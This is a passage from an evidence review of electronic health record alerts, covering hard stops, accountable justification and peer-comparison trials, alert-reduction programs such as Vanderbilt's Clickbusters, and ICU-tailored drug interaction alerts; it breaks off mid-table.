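Powers and colleagues found 32 articles on hard stops for their 2018 systematic review. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that care delivery improved in 11 of the 15 studies that measured it, and patients' health improved in half of the studies that measured it. The improvements included fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic drug reactions and fewer unnecessary MRI scans for back pain.

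Only four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In one of these, a hard stop against duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a soft stop. In the fourth study, where doctors had to renew orders for physical restraints, both kinds of alert improved renewal compared with no alert, with no difference between them.

None of the studies compared adverse event rates between hard and soft stops. The review therefore provides stronger evidence that blocks change behavior than that they make patients safer. Success in blocking duplicate blood tests is also weak evidence for blocking a drug that a patient may need that day, because mistakenly delaying a duplicate test seldom does much harm.

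Researchers can look for harm from delays without waiting for a rare injury. *Stewardship prompts to improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia* (Gohil, 2024) reports a randomized trial of prompts about antibiotic choice that did not block orders. The prompts changed neither the length of hospital stay nor the number of days before transfer to intensive care. The same measures would suit a trial of an alert that blocks antibiotic orders.

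Ten of the studies that Powers and colleagues reviewed reported how users reacted, and three found that staff disliked the hard stops and worked around them:

- One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Some stopped using the template, and documentation did not increase.
- In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block.
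- Doctors who had to complete a pain assessment often took the fastest route through it, even when this left inaccurate or contradictory information in the record.

These workarounds can be worse than an override. A doctor who dismisses a soft stop leaves a record that she disagreed with it, but a false entry looks like compliance and may mislead the next person who reads the chart. Software usually can't check whether a required answer is true. Some US prescribers, for example, had to answer yes or no when asked whether an opioid prescription complied with state law, according to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*.

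Staff accepted hard stops more readily where hospitals involved them in the design, revised the alerts several times and responded quickly to complaints. In one study, the researchers thought acceptance was good because hard stops were rare. Successful hard stops may therefore work less well if a hospital adds many of them.

### When a block does more good than harm

The argument for blocking is strongest for orders that are almost never right. In one study described earlier, reviewers judged only 0.5% of overrides of the most severe interaction alerts to be appropriate. A block on doses above a fixed maximum would have stopped the UCSF overdose. A block stops the order even if a tired clinician doesn't notice which of many similar warnings is serious.

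The argument against blocking is that a rule can't allow for exceptions that aren't in the software's data. The data may show that a patient takes warfarin, but not that the doctors have tried the alternatives or plan to check the patient's clotting every day. A soft stop lets the doctor use that knowledge, but patients can be harmed when she dismisses a correct warning.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Compared with a soft stop, a block does more good than harm if:

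(1 − j) × k × H > j × D

j is the share of affected orders that are justified, and k is the share of unjustified orders that clinicians would keep after a soft stop. H is the average harm when an unjustified order goes ahead, and D is the average harm from delaying a justified one. The formula assumes the block stops every unjustified order and delays every justified one.

The table shows how much more harmful the average delay can be than the average unjustified order before the block does more harm than good. This assumes that clinicians would keep 90% of unjustified orders after a soft stop.

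| Share of orders that are justified | Highest ratio of D to H at which the block is better |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 179 |
| 5% | 17 |
| 50% | 0.9 |

Delaying a justified order can do much more harm on average than letting an unjustified one through, because most unjustified orders injure nobody. If one unjustified order in 50 causes serious bleeding and one delay in three causes equally serious harm, the average harm from a delay is about 17 times as great. The block is then worthwhile only if no more than about 5% of the orders it stops are justified. A hospital where pharmacists catch many errors has less to gain from a block, because fewer unjustified orders reach patients.

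A high severity rating therefore isn't enough to justify a block. The hospital also needs to know how often the order is right, which it could learn from a chart review of past overrides, and how quickly a patient who needs the drug can get it, which it could learn by testing the release procedure at night.

### Ways to release a blocked order

Several designs keep the block but let a justified order through. The Philadelphia trial tested two of these together, release by a pharmacist and the exception for *Pneumocystis* prevention, so it can't show how well either would have worked alone. Ordering fell sharply, but treatment was delayed even with a pharmacist available. A doctor still has to realize that she should call, find the time and reach someone who can release the order.

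A hospital could instead ask another doctor to release the order. This works best if the second doctor checks the patient's records independently. A colleague who has just heard the first doctor's reasons may agree as readily as the pharmacist at UCSF did. At night, a second doctor may also be harder to reach than a pharmacist.

At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors can override some drug interaction alerts by entering a password. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied this system in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. The system was already in use, and the study did not compare it with ordinary alerts in a randomized trial. A password slows the doctor down without making the patient wait for someone else to approve the order, but it adds no second opinion, and typing it can become a habit.

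An emergency exception would let a doctor give the drug at once and have a pharmacist review the order afterward. The Philadelphia alert allowed for urgent need, but the doctor still had to phone first, so the trial did not test this design. With such an exception, doctors might start to call ordinary orders urgent. A hospital could detect this by counting how often each doctor uses the exception and reviewing a sample of the charts.

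A hospital could also set each blocking rule to turn off on a fixed date unless a committee renews it. The trial did not test automatic expiry, but its monthly reviews served a similar purpose, since they found the four delays and led the board to end the block. Outside a trial, a hospital would have to appoint someone to do these reviews. The reviewer would need to search for patients who went without a drug, because a log of blocked orders would show each of them as a success.

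## Trials of written justification and peer comparison

Written justification and peer comparison add social pressure but, unlike a hard stop, leave the decision to the prescriber. Researchers have tested them mainly on orders for unneeded antibiotics and routine tests, rather than on drug-safety alerts.

Accountable justification requires a clinician who goes ahead with a discouraged order to explain why in the patient's record, where colleagues can read it. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a systematic review, describes an early antibiotic trial of this approach. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for an infection that antibiotics rarely help, an alert summarized the guideline and asked for a reason in free text. If she left the box empty, the record would state that she had given no justification, but if she cancelled the order, nothing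 appeared there. The alert is a soft stop, but unlike a private reason menu, it makes her answer part of the patient's chart.

In peer comparison, clinicians receive regular emails showing how their prescribing compares with that of the best performers. The emails are separate from the order screen, so they don't add to the number of alerts.

Both methods are meant to change doctors' motivation. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for the main antibiotic trial, argues that education will achieve little if doctors already know the guideline and prescribe antibiotics anyway. They may do so out of habit, for example, or because the patient expects a prescription.

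### Antibiotics for respiratory infections

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested written justification and peer comparison with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They also tested suggested alternatives, a method in which the record system displayed other treatments. The trial covered infections such as colds, acute bronchitis and influenza, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics.

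The researchers randomly assigned whole practices, so colleagues in the same practice received the same treatment. They randomized each practice separately for each of the three methods. This "factorial" design produces eight combinations, from none of the methods to all three, with about six practices in each. Roughly half of the practices receive any given method, so researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them with the other half. All clinicians, including the controls, also received education about the guidelines.

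Clinicians received the peer comparison emails monthly for 18 months. Those in the best tenth of their region learned that they were a "top performer", and the rest that they were "not a top performer". Each email gave the clinician's own rate of inappropriate prescribing, and clinicians outside the top tenth also saw the top performers' rate.

The table shows the share of these visits at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic.

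| | Start of trial | Month 18 | Difference in change from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

Accountable justification and peer comparison reduced prescribing significantly more than education alone. Prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control practices, which received only education. The education may have helped, and clinicians may have prescribed more carefully because they knew researchers were watching, but rates were already in long-term decline. A hospital that introduced one of these methods without a control group would probably attribute the whole fall to it.

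Suggested alternatives did not have a statistically significant effect. This fits the designers' theory, because a list of other treatments gives the doctor information but no social reason to use it. But the estimated effect was almost as large as that of peer comparison, and its confidence interval only just included zero, so the trial doesn't show that suggesting alternatives works less well than sending the emails.

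*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot of the same three methods, shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Prescribing for infections that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits in a year, but none of the methods was significantly associated with the fall. Although the pilot may have been too small to detect an effect, something else must have caused much of the improvement.

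### A year after the interventions ended

*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed the clinicians for another 12 months after the prompts and emails stopped. The results below come from *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The starting figures are about one percentage point higher than the final figures in the original trial.

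| | When the interventions ended | 12 months later | Gap from control at the end | Gap 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

The difference between accountable justification and control shrank by about four fifths, partly because prescribing kept falling in the control practices. Only the peer comparison group still differed significantly from control. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians soon noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image. The emails kept each clinician's performance private, so public shaming can't explain the result, although an outside pharmacist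 told CIDRAP that "public shaming works".

The lasting advantage of peer comparison is also less certain than it appears in the last column, because that group's prescribing rate was already 4.2 points lower than the control group's before the trial began. From the start of the trial to the end of the follow-up year, prescribing fell by 13.6 points with peer comparison, 13.0 with accountable justification and 12.3 in the control group. These differences are small, although in relative terms prescribing still fell more with peer comparison (68%) than in the control group (51%). This calculation combines figures from two separate analyses, so it is only a rough check.

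Another program of education and peer comparison also lost some of its effect when the feedback stopped. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits at 29 practices. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before the program, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback ended, so about half of the improvement disappeared. The study compared periods rather than randomized groups, so other changes over time may have affected all three figures.

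Linder said in USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* that clinics might want to keep the interventions permanently. These trials don't show whether clinicians would still respond after several years. A justification prompt is itself an alert, and clinicians may learn to answer it without thinking.

### Unneeded tests and diabetes drugs in older patients

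In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to three kinds of overuse. Their 18-month trial included 371 clinicians at 60 primary care practices in the Chicago area. Half the practices received alerts and brief education, and the other half received only the education.

HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests* (2024) describes two alerts. The first appeared when a clinician ordered a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man aged 76 or older. It began, "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends". The second covered urine tests in women aged 65 or older without specific symptoms. If the clinician continued with either test, the system asked for a reason and displayed it in the chart under "Testing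 Justification". If the clinician gave none, the system inserted "No justification given".

The third alert warned about overtreating diabetes in patients aged 75 or older. Drugs such as insulin can push an older patient's blood sugar dangerously low. The alert described this danger and suggested a reasonable target, but did not prompt clinicians for a justification.

| Outcome | Alerts: before | Alerts: after | Control: before | Control: after | Adjusted difference in change (95% confidence interval) |
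|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests per 100 eligible men | 32.0 | 28.5 | 28.2 | 32.4 | −8.7 (−10.2 to −7.1) |
| Women without a recorded reason per 100 given a urine test | 33.7 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 24.9 | −5.5 (−7.0 to −3.6) |

The alerts seem to have worked more by preventing a rise in PSA testing than by reducing testing. After adjustment, the annual rate barely changed in the alert group (−0.4 per 100 men) but rose by 8.2 in the control group. An error in the randomization had left the groups unbalanced. At the average practice in the alert group, 30.9 of every 100 eligible men had the test in the year before the trial, compared with 18.7 in the control group. Practices with unusually high rates often move back toward the average without intervention, which could account for part of the difference in how the rates changed.

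The effect on diabetes overtreatment was much smaller, a difference of −1.4 per 100 patients (−2.9 to −0.03). The lack of a justification prompt may be one reason, but stopping a drug that a patient has taken for years is also harder than not ordering a test, so the trial can't show how much the prompt mattered. It also can't separate the effects of accountability, warnings about harm and statements about what colleagues do, because the testing alerts combined all three.

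The diabetes alert may have had an unwanted effect. Among previously overtreated patients, very high blood sugar became slightly more common with the alert, by 0.47 per 100 patients (0.04 to 1.20). The researchers found no increase in emergency care for high blood sugar or urinary infections.

HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports a follow-up which found that the effect on urine testing persisted a year after the alerts were turned off, but the effect on PSA testing did not. Clinicians may have formed a new habit for urine tests. The result also shows that a prompt at the order screen can keep its effect after it is removed, although the antibiotic follow-up might suggest otherwise.

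A trial at NYU Langone Health in New York tested a larger package of prompts from March 2020 to September 2021, also aiming to reduce overtreatment of diabetes in patients aged 75 or older. The package combined six tools in the record system with monthly peer comparison emails. A pilot at two clinics had improved adherence to the guideline by about five percentage points, but the full trial found no significant difference from usual care after 6, 12 or 18 months. The pandemic may have interfered, though the Chicago trial ran during much of the same period.

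*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reasons in the comments clinicians left on alerts before, during and after the trial. Comments were optional, and clinicians commented on only 764 of the 66,634 alerts (1.2%). In 308 comments, they disagreed with the guideline, for example because they thought the risk of overtreatment was low. Another 203 were about workflow, such as an alert that reached the wrong clinician, and 69 were about what the patient wanted. The odds that a clinician acted on an alert were 32% lower when other alerts appeared at the same visit.

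Disagreement with the guideline matters most here because social pressure depends on doctors accepting the same standard. A doctor who thinks the standard is wrong for her patient can easily justify an override and has little reason to be embarrassed by a low ranking.

Reviews of similar trials also report mixed results. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* found that peer comparison improved prescribing in four of seven studies, and two of the three unsuccessful ones were pilots. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* found that methods based on accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone. That finding concerns how often inappropriate prescribing fell, not by how much.

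### Effects on job satisfaction

Peer comparison can make doctors unhappier without improving care. Reiff, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being*, studied 199 primary care physicians at UCLA Health for five months. The physicians all received monthly emails with a score for preventive care, the share of recommended measures, such as screening tests, that their patients had completed. They were randomly assigned by clinic to one of three groups:

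- The control group saw only their own scores.
- The second group also saw their relative standing and a list naming the "Top 25 Primary Care Physicians".
- The third group received the same emails as the second, and the leaders of their clinics attended training on how to support them.

Peer comparison did not significantly increase the share of due preventive measures that physicians ordered. Physicians ordered 9.4% of due measures in the control group, 10.5% with peer comparison, and 9.9% with peer comparison and leadership training.

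Average job satisfaction was 5.47 out of 7 in the control group and 4.95 with peer comparison alone. Burnout, on a scale where 5 is worst, was 1.93 in the control group and 2.47 with peer comparison alone. Both differences were statistically significant, and job satisfaction was still lower four months after the emails stopped. When peer comparison was combined with leadership training, neither measure differed significantly from control. Physicians who received peer comparison alone also felt less supported by their leaders, which may explain the harm. Some called the ranking inappropriate or objected to leaders judging their work by a single number.

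The researchers had not predicted this harm, and they measured it in April 2020, early in the pandemic. But the pandemic affected all three groups, and adjusting for the number of COVID-19 patients each physician saw did not change the result.

In the 2016 antibiotic trial, peer comparison did not seem to reduce job satisfaction. Doctor, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician Job Satisfaction After Peer Comparison Feedback*, analyzed a survey from the end of the trial. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.11 points higher in the peer comparison group than in the others (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.42). The interval excludes a drop of 0.32 points or more, which the researchers had defined as important.

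The survey measured satisfaction only once and did not measure burnout. Of its respondents, 84 were in the peer comparison group and 117 were not, although the trial had assigned about half of the clinicians to that group. If unhappy recipients of the emails were less likely to answer, the survey would understate the harm.

Doctor and colleagues think the design of the emails explains the different results. In the antibiotic trial, performance was private, any number of clinicians could tie for the top group, and clinicians controlled their own prescribing. At UCLA, the emails publicly named 25 winners, and a physician's score depended partly on whether patients turned up for their tests. Neither trial varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which matters.

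### Changing the diagnosis instead of the treatment

A clinician can improve her antibiotic score by changing the diagnosis she records. Suppose she sees 100 patients with colds and prescribes antibiotics to 20 of them. If she records 10 of those 20 as having bacterial sinusitis, which can justify an antibiotic, her rate of inappropriate prescribing falls from 20% to 11% (10 of the remaining 90 colds), even though she still writes 20 prescriptions. Changing the diagnosis can also avoid a justification prompt that appears only for certain diagnoses.

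Measuring prescriptions across all respiratory diagnoses helps to detect relabeling, because moving a patient from one category to another doesn't change the total. In the pilot trial, this overall rate fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, and the rate for sinusitis and sore throat fell from 50.3% to 44.7%. Relabeling can't explain all of this decline, although a clinician could still evade the measure by recording a diagnosis unrelated to respiratory infection. The main result of the 2016 trial is more vulnerable to relabeling, because it counts only visits with a diagnosis that doesn't call for antibiotics.

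The Chicago trial's measure of unnecessary urine testing had a similar weakness. It counted a test as unnecessary if the record contained no code for a relevant symptom, so clinicians could appear to order fewer unnecessary tests by entering more codes. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully distinguish unnecessary testing from poor documentation.

Their counts suggest that clinicians ordered fewer tests and that added codes were not the main explanation. If clinicians had kept ordering the same tests but recorded more reasons, the number of tested women with a recorded reason would have risen. Instead it fell from 3,908 to 3,232 (17%) in the alert group and from 3,752 to 3,408 (9%) in the control group. The total number of women tested fell by 28% in the alert group and 12% in the control group. Some relabeling could still have occurred. Relabeling could hardly have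 affected the PSA results, because that measure counted every test in men without a history of prostate cancer, whatever the stated reason.

### Whether these methods would work for dangerous drug interactions

Antibiotics for colds are well suited to peer comparison, because clinicians face the decision often and should nearly always decide not to prescribe. In the follow-up year, the clinicians in the antibiotic trial had 7,489 relevant visits, or about 30 each. Dangerous drug orders are much rarer. At the rate in the earlier worked example, a clinician who enters 1,000 orders a year enters five dangerous ones. Suppose the software flags all five and every clinician has a one-in-five chance of wrongly overriding each alert. By chance alone, about a third of clinicians would make no mistakes in a year (0.8⁵) and about a quarter would make two or more, so an emailed ranking would mostly reflect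 luck.

Ranking clinicians by their override rates would give larger numbers but reward the wrong behavior. In the worked example, where 4.3% of alerts are true, a clinician who judges every alert correctly overrides 95.7% of them. A colleague who accepts half of all alerts at random overrides far fewer but changes hundreds of safe orders and misses half of the flagged dangers. A fair ranking would need chart reviews, but reviewers' criteria differ so much that reviewers in two Boston studies judged 12% and 68.2% of overrides of interaction alerts appropriate.

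Written justification could transfer more easily than peer comparison because it applies to a single order and doesn't require ranking clinicians. A visible reason might also help with patient care. If a doctor writes that she will check a patient's clotting on Thursday, a pharmacist can check on Friday whether she did.

But if doctors had to write a reason at every alert, and each answer took 30 seconds, the 1,040 alerts in the worked example would take almost nine hours, nearly all of it spent defending safe orders. They would soon start pasting in a stock phrase. A hospital would do better to reserve the request for a reason for drug combinations that are almost never right, or for common habits that go against a clear norm, such as adding an anti-inflammatory painkiller to warfarin.

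In the Philadelphia trial of that combination, an alert that required a reason did no better than a passive one. Letting colleagues read the reason might have made a difference, but the antibiotic and testing trials don't show whether it did, because they compared visible justification with education alone, not with a reason that colleagues couldn't see.

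## Studies of removing, ranking and tailoring alerts

A hospital can also leave the decision with the prescriber and change which warnings she sees. Some studies of such changes measure the number of alerts, some the share that clinicians accept, and some what happens to patients. Alert counts can fall and acceptance rates can rise without patients doing any better. Suppose the clinicians in the earlier worked example act on 36 of their 1,040 alerts, an acceptance rate of 3.5%. If the hospital removes 500 false alerts and nobody prescribes differently, the rate rises to 6.7%, although clinicians still correct the same 36 orders.

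### Clickbusters at Vanderbilt

An alert review program starts by listing every alert, how often it fires, how often clinicians override it and who is responsible for it. Reviewers then decide whether to retire each alert, rewrite its rule, restrict it to certain patients or staff, make it passive or leave it alone. After a change, someone has to check whether patients are missing care that the alert used to prompt.

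Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran two rounds of such a program, called Clickbusters, in 2020. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital had 419 rule-based alerts, such as flu vaccine reminders, which fired 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of these weekly alerts. Of the weekly total, 42,982 were interruptive, and clinicians accepted 9.1% of those.

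The organizers sorted the alerts into 141 groups and recorded who had built each alert, which technical team maintained it and which clinician knew the subject. They also gave each group a burden score equal to the number of firings plus ten times the number of interruptive overrides. The flu vaccine alerts, with 39,740 firings and 6,681 interruptive overrides a week, scored 106,550. The score counts justified and mistaken overrides equally, so it shows which alerts take up the most effort but not which ones are wrong.

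Volunteers, most of them clinicians with training in building alerts, chose alerts to review. The full process has ten steps, which come down to the following:

1. Find out when and why the alert fires, how often clinicians accept it and what earlier teams changed.
2. Examine a random sample of firings, read the override comments and write to the people who see the alert most.
3. Check current guidelines and consult local specialists.
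4. Decide whether the hospital still needs the alert and, if so, how to improve it.
5. Discuss the change with clinical leaders, then build, test and release it.
6. Monitor the alert and related measures of care.

According to VUMC (2022), the program's sponsors decided on the proposed changes themselves or referred them to a clinical committee. One interruptive alert warned of high blood pressure in children, and a volunteer replaced it with a marker beside the reading in the chart's sidebar.

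The 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off 10. The changes removed 71,227 firings a week. McCoy and colleagues report this as a 15.43% reduction, but they added percentages from two rounds with different starting volumes. The reduction was 14.6% of the original 488,425 weekly firings. One unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 40,813 of the removed firings, and without it the reduction would have been 6.2%. VUMC describes all 71,227 as interruptive alerts, which can't be right because the hospital had only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week.

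The method of adjusting for seasonal and pandemic changes may also exaggerate the effect. If unmodified alerts fired 20% less often after a round, the researchers attributed 80% of the drop in modified alerts to the program. This is correct for an alert that was turned off, but it overstates the effect for one that still fires. For example, an alert that fell from 1,000 firings to 600 would have fallen to 800 without the modification. The modification therefore prevented 200 firings, but the researchers' calculation gives 320.

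Clickbusters was also a contest, with trophies and gift cards. Volunteers could earn up to 15 points for each alert, multiplied by its burden and complexity. Only 5 of the 15 were for evaluating the change afterward, so someone who skipped that step could earn two thirds of the points. McCoy and colleagues report the fall in firings, but not whether acceptance rose or whether any patient missed care that a retired alert would have prompted.

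The program took about 120 hours to prepare, and volunteers spent anywhere from 2 hours to more than 20. Indiana University Health moved faster, removing more than 100 rules in eight months with little analysis beforehand and bringing its alerts below 800,000 a month, according to Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns*. Removing rules this way brings relief sooner, but the hospital may not learn which of them were useful. At St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, a group of doctors, pharmacists and other staff meets regularly to evaluate alerts, according to Medical Xpress' *Customized drug interaction alerts address alert fatigue, protect patients* (2019).

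### Ranking interactions by severity

Tiering ranks alerts by severity so that only the most serious ones interrupt clinicians. In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues compared inpatient alert logs from two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one hospital tiered its alerts. Clinicians there accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

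The hospital with tiers used a hard stop to block the most dangerous combinations, which partly explains the 100%. Medium-severity alerts give a fairer comparison, because clinicians at both hospitals could override them. Clinicians accepted 29% of these alerts with tiers and 10% without, the figures Wright and colleagues cite. The ranking may not explain all of this difference, since the two hospitals had different staff and patients.

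Other results are less encouraging. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno and colleagues' findings with an outpatient study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones. At the teaching hospital described earlier, prescribers overrode most "very severe" alerts.

One reason may be that the ratings don't fit the patients. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, which draws on a panel of experts, explains that database vendors rate each interaction for a generic situation because they know little about the individual patient. The field also has no agreed number of severity levels or names for them. One panelist argued that an interaction should rank as more severe when doctors have an easy alternative, because they have less reason to accept any risk.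 By that standard, an interaction's ranking would depend on where the doctor works and what else she can prescribe.

### Interaction alerts for intensive care

A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested alerts tailored to intensive care. Patients there take many drugs and often have failing kidneys or livers, which makes drug interactions more dangerous. But staff watch them continuously, which makes some interactions easier to manage. The national drug database behind the units' alerts was originally designed for outpatients.

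A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists first decided which drug interactions were relevant, meaning that doctors should always avoid them or that they called for more monitoring than is standard in intensive care. *Improving medication safety in the Intensive Care* (2020) reports that the panel agreed on 139 of 148 interactions and judged 53 of those 139 (38%) not relevant.

*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the design of a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit starts in the control condition and switches to the intervention in a randomized order. The researchers planned to switch one unit each month. They chose this design because they thought it unethical to take alerts away from units that already used them. Before switching, each unit received two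 reports comparing its drug interactions with those in the other units. Prescribers also received training on site.

The trial included 9,887 patients admitted between September 2018 and September 2019. Its main outcome was the number of high-risk combinations that staff gave per 1,000 drug administrations, calculated for each patient. The average was 35.6 in the control periods and 26.2 with the tailored alerts, which is 26% lower. But units that switched early contributed more patients to the intervention group and fewer to the control group than units that switched late. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5 to 18%).

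Staff also appropriately monitored more of the high-risk combinations they did give, and patients spent less time in intensive care, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. In the protocol, Bakker and colleagues planned to count a combination as handled appropriately if the patient's data showed that staff had taken a recommended precaution, such as a laboratory test or a lower dose. Such data are better evidence than an override reason, because clinicians often don't do the monitoring they promise.

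The trial is strong evidence that the whole package reduced dangerous combinations, but weaker evidence that removing irrelevant alerts did, because the units started from different positions. Five had used interaction alerts for four to six years, and the intervention hid the ones that the panel considered irrelevant but left on warnings about duplicate orders and about interactions that the panel had not assessed. The other four had no interaction alerts before, and the intervention gave their doctors a short list of important ones. The 12% combines both changes, and the reports and training may have contributed too.

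In the doctoral thesis *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*, Bakker (2023) also attributes the shorter stays to the tailored alerts. That result needs confirmation, because a 12% drop in risky combinations seems unlikely to shorten stays much, and length of stay can change over a year for many other reasons.

### Replacing a pop-up with a passive prompt

Doctors at the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York received a COVID-19 alert when they opened the chart of a patient with possible symptoms. The alert prompted them to order infection precautions, such as isolation. By 2022 it was the health system's most frequent interruptive alert, at 8,206 a week. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes three attempts to improve it.

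| Change | Effect on alerts | Symptomatic inpatients with precautions ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 8,206 a week | 23% |
| October 2022: a "Not on Care Team" button | Rose | No clear change |
| February 2023: two symptoms required instead of one | Fell | 14% |
| March 2023: a passive order panel in hospital and urgent care | Fell to 1,449 a week | 61% |

The button probably backfired because it let staff past the alert without turning it off, so it returned the next time they opened the chart. The second change reduced alerts, but precautions became less common, which a count of alerts alone would not have shown.

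The third change moved the prompt to when the doctor ordered a COVID-19 test. If the doctor marked the patient as symptomatic and no precautions were in place, the software added them to the order. Doctors had previously ordered precautions an average of 19.7 minutes after the test, but now ordered them slightly before it.

Much of this improvement probably came from adding the order automatically and at a better time, so the result doesn't show that a passive message alone would work. The study had no control group, and the pandemic and testing habits were changing. Orders for precautions also don't show whether fewer people caught the virus.

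Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, studied an alert at Duke for 19 weeks before and 19 weeks after the hospital changed it to a less intrusive format. The new format was associated with more alert fatigue by their measure, but their before-and-after comparison can't show that the format was the cause.

### Randomized tests of two versions

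A hospital can avoid the problems of before-and-after comparisons by randomly assigning two versions of an alert and running them at the same time. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports such a test of an alert recommending a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. Some primary care clinicians saw a commercial version, and others saw one redesigned to follow published advice on good alerts.

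| | Redesigned alert | Commercial alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 106 | 59 |
| Patients | 61 | 26 |
| Not dismissed outright | 66 (62%) | 17 (29%) |
| Beta-blocker prescribed | 15 (14%) | 0 |

Clinicians were more than twice as likely to engage with the redesigned alert, but they prescribed the drug after only 15 of the 66 alerts they hadn't dismissed. Reporting only engagement would have made the alert look far more effective than it was. The better version also appeared more often, so minimizing the number of alerts would have been the wrong goal here.

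The test was small, and several alerts could concern the same patient. Still, 15 of 61 patients received a prescription with one version and none of 26 did with the other, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison doesn't show which part of the redesign mattered.

### Sending alerts to pharmacists

A hospital can also change who receives an alert. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts and compared how often prescribers followed the advice under different designs. They excluded hard stops.

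Some studies measured acceptance by counting clicks in the alert window, and others by searching the chart for a later change to the order. Three studies used both methods on the same alerts. Acceptance was 26% by clicks and 41% by chart search in one study, 40% and 66% in another, and 18% and 47% in the third. A chart search finds changes that the doctor makes after closing the alert, but it can also count changes she would have made anyway. A hospital that switched from counting clicks to searching charts could therefore appear to double its acceptance rate without changing any alerts.

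Hussain and colleagues compared designs using the 22 studies that searched the chart. Prescribers accepted an average of 39% of pop-up alerts in 15 of these studies and 62% of advice delivered without pop-ups in the other seven. Tiering, shortcuts for correcting an order and mandatory override reasons were all common, but only tailoring alerts to the recipient's role appeared to raise acceptance. This meant sending the alert to a pharmacist, who contacted the prescriber if necessary.

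This finding comes from four studies and inspection of a graph, not from a trial that randomly assigned alerts to pharmacists or prescribers. Some of the pharmacist studies concerned antibiotic choice or doses for patients with poor kidney function, and doctors may find such advice easier to follow than a warning about a drug interaction. Hussain and colleagues suggest that prescribers may find a pharmacist's advice more polite than an alert, that sending alerts to pharmacists fits how the two professions already work, and that pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings.

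If filtering is the main reason, prescribers accept a larger share of the alerts they see because a pharmacist has already screened out false ones. This saves prescribers time but adds to the pharmacist's work, and a pharmacist who receives every alert could also become fatigued.

*Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a warning against hiding alerts from experienced doctors, because even experts can forget things or lose concentration. These doctors presumably know the common interactions, but a rule based on their qualifications can't predict when they will need a reminder.

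### What the studies measured

The table lists reductions in alerts and increases in acceptance separately from changes in care. A dash means the findings above do not include that result.

| Change | Number of alerts | Acceptance | Care given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbusters | 14.6% fewer | – | – |
| Severity tiers | – | Higher | – |
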